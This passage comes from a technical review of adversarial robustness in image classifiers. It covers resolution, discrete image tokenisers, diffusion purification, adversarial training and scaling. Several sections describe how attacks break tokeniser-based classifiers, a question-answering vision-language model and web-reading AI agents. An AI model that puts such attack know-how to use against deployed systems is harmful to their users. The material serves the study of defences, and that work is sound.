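Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue for keeping the ratio between the strength of the image and the strength of the attack fixed. A photograph's average squared pixel value stays about the same at different resolutions, so its L2 length grows as √d. To keep the ratio constant, the attack's L2 length must also grow as √d, which is the same as fixing the MSE. They chose this ratio because they think the eye responds to it, though they acknowledge that the eye's sensitivity also depends on spatial frequency.

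Viewing conditions support their choice, at least roughly. If a large picture is shown at the same physical size as a small one, its pixels are smaller and the eye blends neighbouring pixels. By the block-averaging argument, this blending can only make a change with a fixed MSE fainter. If each pixel keeps its physical size instead, the picture grows on the screen and a change with the same MSE has the same strength at every point.

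A conspicuous local change can still have a low MSE. A perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 can turn seven pixels of a 400×400 image from black to white. A viewer might notice this, but the MSE over the whole image is only 0.00004. An L-infinity budget rules out such a change and, like MSE, keeps the same meaning per pixel value at every image size. These two measures are better guides to visibility than L2 when comparing resolutions, though a test with human viewers would be better than either.

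### Results that favour larger pictures

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that higher resolution can improve robust accuracy. The researchers adversarially trained networks on 224×224 images at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, then tested them at other sizes without further training. All eight networks in their main comparison, both convolutional and transformer, did best at 256 or 288 pixels. Robust accuracy at 4/255 improved by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The table gives the accuracy of their large ConvNeXt.

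| L-infinity budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

These results are compatible with those of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who measured how easily correct answers could be overturned rather than robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures multiplied by the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correct under attack. At 4/255, that share was 73.9% at 224 pixels and 73.6% at 288, so nearly all of the gain came from higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. At 8/255, the share fell from 40.1% to 38.4%, and to 36.1% at 320 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and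 colleagues also note that networks for larger pictures may do better overall under very small attacks because they start with higher accuracy.

The range of sizes was also much narrower. Going from 224 to 288 pixels raises d by a factor of 1.65, compared with 39 in the other study. In the ImageNet tests of L2 attacks with a fixed change per pixel value, higher resolution brought only marginal gains.

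Networks trained on very small pictures can be less robust to attack than those trained on somewhat larger ones. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 pictures and trained ordinary networks at each size. They measured robustness only on pictures that the networks had classified correctly. Robustness first rose with size and then fell, though the initial rise did not appear under one L2 attack. They suspect that networks trained on the smallest pictures fit their training data too closely (overfitting), since accuracy on new, unaltered pictures was also lower.

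*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) compares MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images at 14, 28 and 56 pixels a side. Without a defence, classifiers resisted attacks best on the smallest images in all but one case. With JPEG compression or a smoothing method, they tended to do better on larger images at attack budgets up to 8/255, probably because compression destroys more of the useful detail in a small image. At 16/255, accuracy on the largest images dropped sharply in many tests. As with other compression defences, the apparent benefit could shrink under an attack designed for the defence.

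Larger images may also make an attack easier to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that a detector of altered images worked better against PGD and three other attacks as image size rose from 32 to 128 pixels. Small changes that add up inside a classifier can presumably add up inside a detector too. But two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier remained equally effective at every size.

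Higher resolution also helps with some difficult, unaltered photographs. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), four convolutional networks scored 12% to 14% at 224 pixels and 19% to 22% at 320 pixels on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. This is evidence that detail helps recognition, but the scores don't measure resistance to an attacker.

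### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would separate the number of pixels from the detail they contain by using three versions of the same photographs: large originals, small copies made by block averaging, and the small copies enlarged to the original size by repeating pixels. The enlarged copies have as many pixels as the originals but no more detail than the small copies.

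Researchers would adversarially train similar networks on each version, using the same L-infinity budget, such as 4/255, and filters that cover the same part of the scene. They would then run adaptive attacks and report ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy, and the smallest change that fools each network, measured in both L-infinity and MSE. Viewers could judge which changes are visible at a fixed screen size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came closest to this design, but they used small networks and far weaker attacks.

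The small-picture network, with block averaging in front of it, would be the baseline. If networks trained on the enlarged copies did worse than this baseline, the extra values alone would be making training less effective. If those networks matched the baseline but networks trained on the originals did worse, the fine detail would be the cause. If the networks trained on the originals had the highest robust accuracy, reducing resolution would be a poor defence, even if ordinary training makes large pictures easier to attack.

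## Does encoding or training decide how robust a classifier is?

Image tokenisers offer a more direct test than smaller pictures of whether encoding decides robustness. A tokeniser is a learned encoder that turns an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, so a classifier built on one receives codes instead of pixel intensities. If raw intensities were the main cause of fragility, this change should make the classifier more robust even without adversarial training.

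### Codes from a fixed list

A tokeniser has an encoder network and a codebook. The encoder turns a picture into T short lists of numbers, called embeddings, h₁ to h_T. The codebook contains K codes of the same length, e₁ to e_K, and the tokeniser replaces each embedding with the nearest one:

$$q_i=\arg\min_{k}\|h_i-e_k\|_2$$

Engineers train the encoder and codebook together with a decoder that rebuilds the picture, so the codes keep most of the visible content. Many models that handle both text and pictures use tokenisers, because the models can process the codes much as they process words.

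If e₁ is the nearest code to an embedding h, the distance from h to the boundary with another code e₂ is

$$\frac{\|h-e_2\|_2^2-\|h-e_1\|_2^2}{2\,\|e_1-e_2\|_2}$$

For example, if the codes are 0 and 1, an embedding of 0.3 is 0.2 from the boundary at 0.5. Moving it towards 1 by less than 0.2 leaves its code at 0, while moving it further changes the code to 1.

Rounding may not protect the classifier because it comes after the encoder, where thousands of small pixel changes may already have added up to a large change in the embeddings. For a neuron with weights of ±1/√d, changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 2/255 can shift the weighted sum by 0.0078 × 388, or about 3.0. If neighbouring codes are 1 apart, that shift crosses three rounding boundaries.

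In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) built an attack that moves the embeddings as far as possible from their original values. It needs neither the label nor the codebook, yet it was often nearly as effective as an attack on the whole classifier. To attack the whole classifier, they used the real codes on the forward pass and ignored the rounding on the backward pass, much as Athalye and colleagues had done against rounded pixels.

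UniTok, one of the tested tokenisers, was trained on 1.28 billion captioned pictures and can classify a picture by matching it to category names. Its accuracy on Imagenette, an easy ten-category subset of ImageNet, fell from 99.2% to 0% at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. Its accuracy also fell to 0% on the full ImageNet and on Caltech101, another photo dataset. The accuracy of a classifier built on a different tokeniser, TiTok, fell from 93.6% to 2.6% on Imagenette.

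Even attacks that failed to fool TiTok-based classifiers changed, on average, 125 or 126 of the 128 codes for a picture, so the rounding prevented almost none of the changes to the codes. The classifiers still withstood some of these changes, perhaps because many of the new codes had similar meanings to the old ones.

### Adversarial training for the encoder alone

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then trained the encoder to resist the attack on its embeddings. The codebook and everything after it stayed fixed. If θ stands for the encoder's parameters and "orig" marks the original encoder, the aim is

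$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta)-h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

The new encoder is trained to give an attacked image nearly the same embeddings as the original encoder gives the unaltered image. The training used one pass through ImageNet and no labels. The table shows UniTok's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Encoder training budget | Imagenette, unaltered | Imagenette, 2/255 | Imagenette, 4/255 | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
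|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 67.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 99.2% | 92.1% | 75.0% | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 97.8% | 91.5% | 82.7% | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 95.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 86.3% | 79.6% | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on the task and the perturbation budget used in training. Training at 4/255 did not lower accuracy on Imagenette and lowered it by 0.4 points on ImageNet. Training at 8/255 lowered it by 1.4 points on Imagenette and by 9 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

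The repaired encoder also made a language model that answers questions about pictures more resistant to attack, although nobody retrained the language model. With the original encoder, an attack at 2/255 reduced the model's average accuracy from 66.9% to 10.0%. With an encoder trained at 8/255, the model scored 59.1% on unaltered pictures and 47.1% under attack.

Training the encoder while leaving the codebook unchanged raised robustness from almost none to a substantial amount. Rounding may still contribute once the encoder is stable, because embeddings that stay within their regions produce exactly the same codes. The attacks changed far fewer codes after the TiTok encoders were trained this way. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not train a version without the codebook, so their results do not show how much the rounding adds.

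### Redrawing the picture before classification

Purification keeps the pixel representation but changes the pixel values. A generative model trained on real photographs redraws the image before it reaches the classifier. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the aim as moving an adversarial example back onto the manifold of natural images, so the method fits the view that attacks exploit the space around that manifold, where there are no natural images.

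The added noise is not enough on its own to mask the attack. Noise with a typical size of 0.1 per value is about three times as large as a change of 8/255. But at 32×32, the attack can have a length of up to 1.74 in its chosen direction, where the noise has a typical length of only 0.1. The diffusion model must therefore remove the attacker's pattern, which is unlike a photograph, when it generates the new picture.

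*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the original image. More often, they weaken the attack by smoothing it into a consistent direction, which an attacker can exploit.

Purifiers are also hard to test, because their random noise and long computation can make the gradient hard to estimate. An attacker can approximate the gradient by treating the defence as if it returned its input unchanged, which works fairly well for JPEG compression and simple blurs. A diffusion purifier makes larger, more structured changes even to unaltered pictures, so the approximation is poor and the attack is weaker than it should be.

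On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the diffusion purifier *NADD* (2026) was less robust than adversarially trained networks under PGD but more robust under AutoAttack. The PGD test suits a random defence better because it averaged over the purifier's random choices. These results don't clearly show that purification is more robust than adversarial training.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, have repeatedly lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purifiers, according to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026). The paper also tested defences that need less computation, for AI agents that read web pages as pictures. On 60 web-shop pages, an adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. Both drops are large, although the samples are small and the margins of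 error are wide.

RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each picture, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. Its ranking therefore can't show how good the best purifier is.

### The best adversarially trained networks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The table gives the most robust network in each L-infinity ranking. The newest entry on RobustBench dated from 2024, so later work may have higher scores.

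| Pictures | Budget | Network | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

WideResNets are convolutional networks with many channels, and Swin-L is a transformer. All three networks combine adversarial training with MeanSparse, which is applied after training and replaces internal values close to their average with that average. Like rounding, MeanSparse discards small variations, but it does so inside a network that adversarial training has already made robust.

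These networks are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks, the best of which score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or closely related designs, the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

Much of the progress in adversarial training has come from more pictures. Engineers now use diffusion models to generate millions of synthetic training pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses the diffusion model a second time, as a guide to the classifier's internal representation. During training, the classifier receives an attacked picture while the frozen diffusion model receives the original with some noise added. A small extra network g translates the classifier's representation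 h into the diffusion model's format, and training rewards similarity to the diffusion model's own representation h′:

$$L=L_{\text{adversarial}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h),\,h'\big)$$

Here λ is the strength of the guidance, set to 1.2. After training, the classifier works without the diffusion model, so classifying a new picture takes no extra computation. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. ViT-B/2 is a transformer that uses 2×2 patches.

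| Network | Synthetic pictures | Training epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% | Not reported |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% |

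On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ConvNeXt-B reached 56.42% robust accuracy using a diffusion model for both synthetic pictures and alignment, compared with 54.34% using synthetic pictures alone. Alignment also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.9 points.

A frozen diffusion representation does not replace adversarial training. A simple linear classifier on top of one resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network did, but did much worse than an adversarially trained network against larger ones. Adversarially training the diffusion model's encoder itself reached 55.76% without synthetic data, almost the same as the 55.27% for a WideResNet in the same setting.

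These comparisons suggest that training is the main influence on robustness. With 50 million synthetic pictures and equally long training, the WideResNet and the transformer differ by only 0.6 points in robust accuracy. Adding 20 million pictures and training for longer raised robust accuracy by about 12 points, even with a slightly smaller WideResNet. But all of these networks start from raw pixels, so the comparisons test architecture more than encoding.

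### How far more data and computing power could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether the remaining gap is simply a matter of scale. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, and varied the quality of the pictures. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic pictures, one of these becomes

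$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow, but E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Poorer synthetic pictures raise the floor.

The formulas suggested that the previous record-holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had been trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about 1 point. The largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

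They expect robust accuracy to level off near 90% with further scaling, and reaching that level to take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is at least a hundred million times the computation behind their best network, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and a better training method could change it, but it suggests that simply scaling up current methods is impractical.

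*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also finds that robustness improves slowly with more data, though it uses attacks without access to the network's gradients rather than worst-case attacks. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully chosen pictures were more robust than others trained on far more pictures.

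The forecast ceiling of 90% is partly due to flaws in the test. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify these altered pictures. The researchers judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

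If people recognised every picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Without the invalid pictures, it would be 96.46%, compared with 79.49% for the network. This leaves a gap of about 17 points on pictures that people can still recognise.

Three people from the research team are a very small sample. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the people, so 96.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. Because nobody can compute a person's input gradient, a like-for-like comparison may be impossible.

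### Whether robust networks sort pictures as people do

A network could resist small changes to photographs and still have category boundaries in strange places. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks described earlier. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each picture.

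Each network matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, and guessing would give 50%. An individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The design guarantees part of this result. When two networks always give opposite answers, a person can agree with only one of them, so the average across the networks has to be 50%. But no single network scored far above 50%, which the design would have allowed if others had scored below 50%.

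Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures, which avoids this constraint. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people noticeably more often.

The study included only adversarially trained networks, so it does not show whether adversarial training brings networks' judgments closer to people's than ordinary training does. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that suggests it can. In that work, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

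Other evidence suggests that robustness and similarity to human vision are loosely connected at best. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness to AutoAttack and average similarity to human vision. Salvatore and colleagues found that even robust networks assign high confidence to a much wider range of images than real photographs cover.

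This is expected from the training objective, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures, and the generated pictures were not limited to those neighbourhoods. People still classified many of the generated pictures consistently. A network with a higher score at 4/255 therefore may not have learned the categories people use.

### A fair comparison of encodings

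Adversarial training has a better record under attack than encoding alone, which supports the view that training decides robustness. In 2017, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best network on RobustBench now keeps 75.28% at the same limit, still with raw pixels as input. Encodings without adversarial training have rarely withstood attacks designed for them, and UniTok's codes failed completely at a limit of 2/255.

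Supporters of encoding can reply that the comparison has been uneven. Engineers have spent about a decade improving adversarial training for raw pixels, now with hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures, but have often tested new encodings only with ordinary training. Even so, the pixel networks misclassify many altered pictures that people recognise. A better encoding might let adversarial training produce more robust classifiers, even if the encoding were no use on its own.

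To test that possibility, researchers would need to give several encodings the same training. The most informative set would change one thing at a time:

| Input to the classifier | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Baseline for all the others |
| Pixels rounded to eight levels | Rounding before the network |
| A tokeniser's embeddings, without the codebook | The learned encoder alone |
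| The same embeddings, replaced by codes | Rounding after the encoder |
| The same codes with a smaller codebook | Coarser rounding |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues name codebook size and the method of rounding among the design choices whose effect on robustness is still unknown.

Each version would need one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. All the networks would have to learn from the same pictures, including those used to train the tokeniser, because UniTok's 1.28 billion captioned pictures would otherwise give it an advantage unrelated to its codes. The computing budget would also have to cover both the tokeniser and the classifier.

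The attacker's budget should apply to the original pixels in every case, because the same numerical limit on embeddings or codes would allow different changes to the picture. The attacks should target the whole system and use a suitable approximation for each rounding step, with a gradient-free search as a check. If the encodings differ by only a point or two under the same adversarial training, as the architectures did, the choice of encoding matters little. A ten-point lead for codes over embeddings would mean that rounding helps once the encoder is robust.

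CIFAR-10 would be a practical place to start. A WideResNet-28-10 already reaches 63.35% with one million synthetic images, so the comparison would not need the largest training runs. The main extra work would be training a tokeniser for 32×32 images from scratch on the same data.
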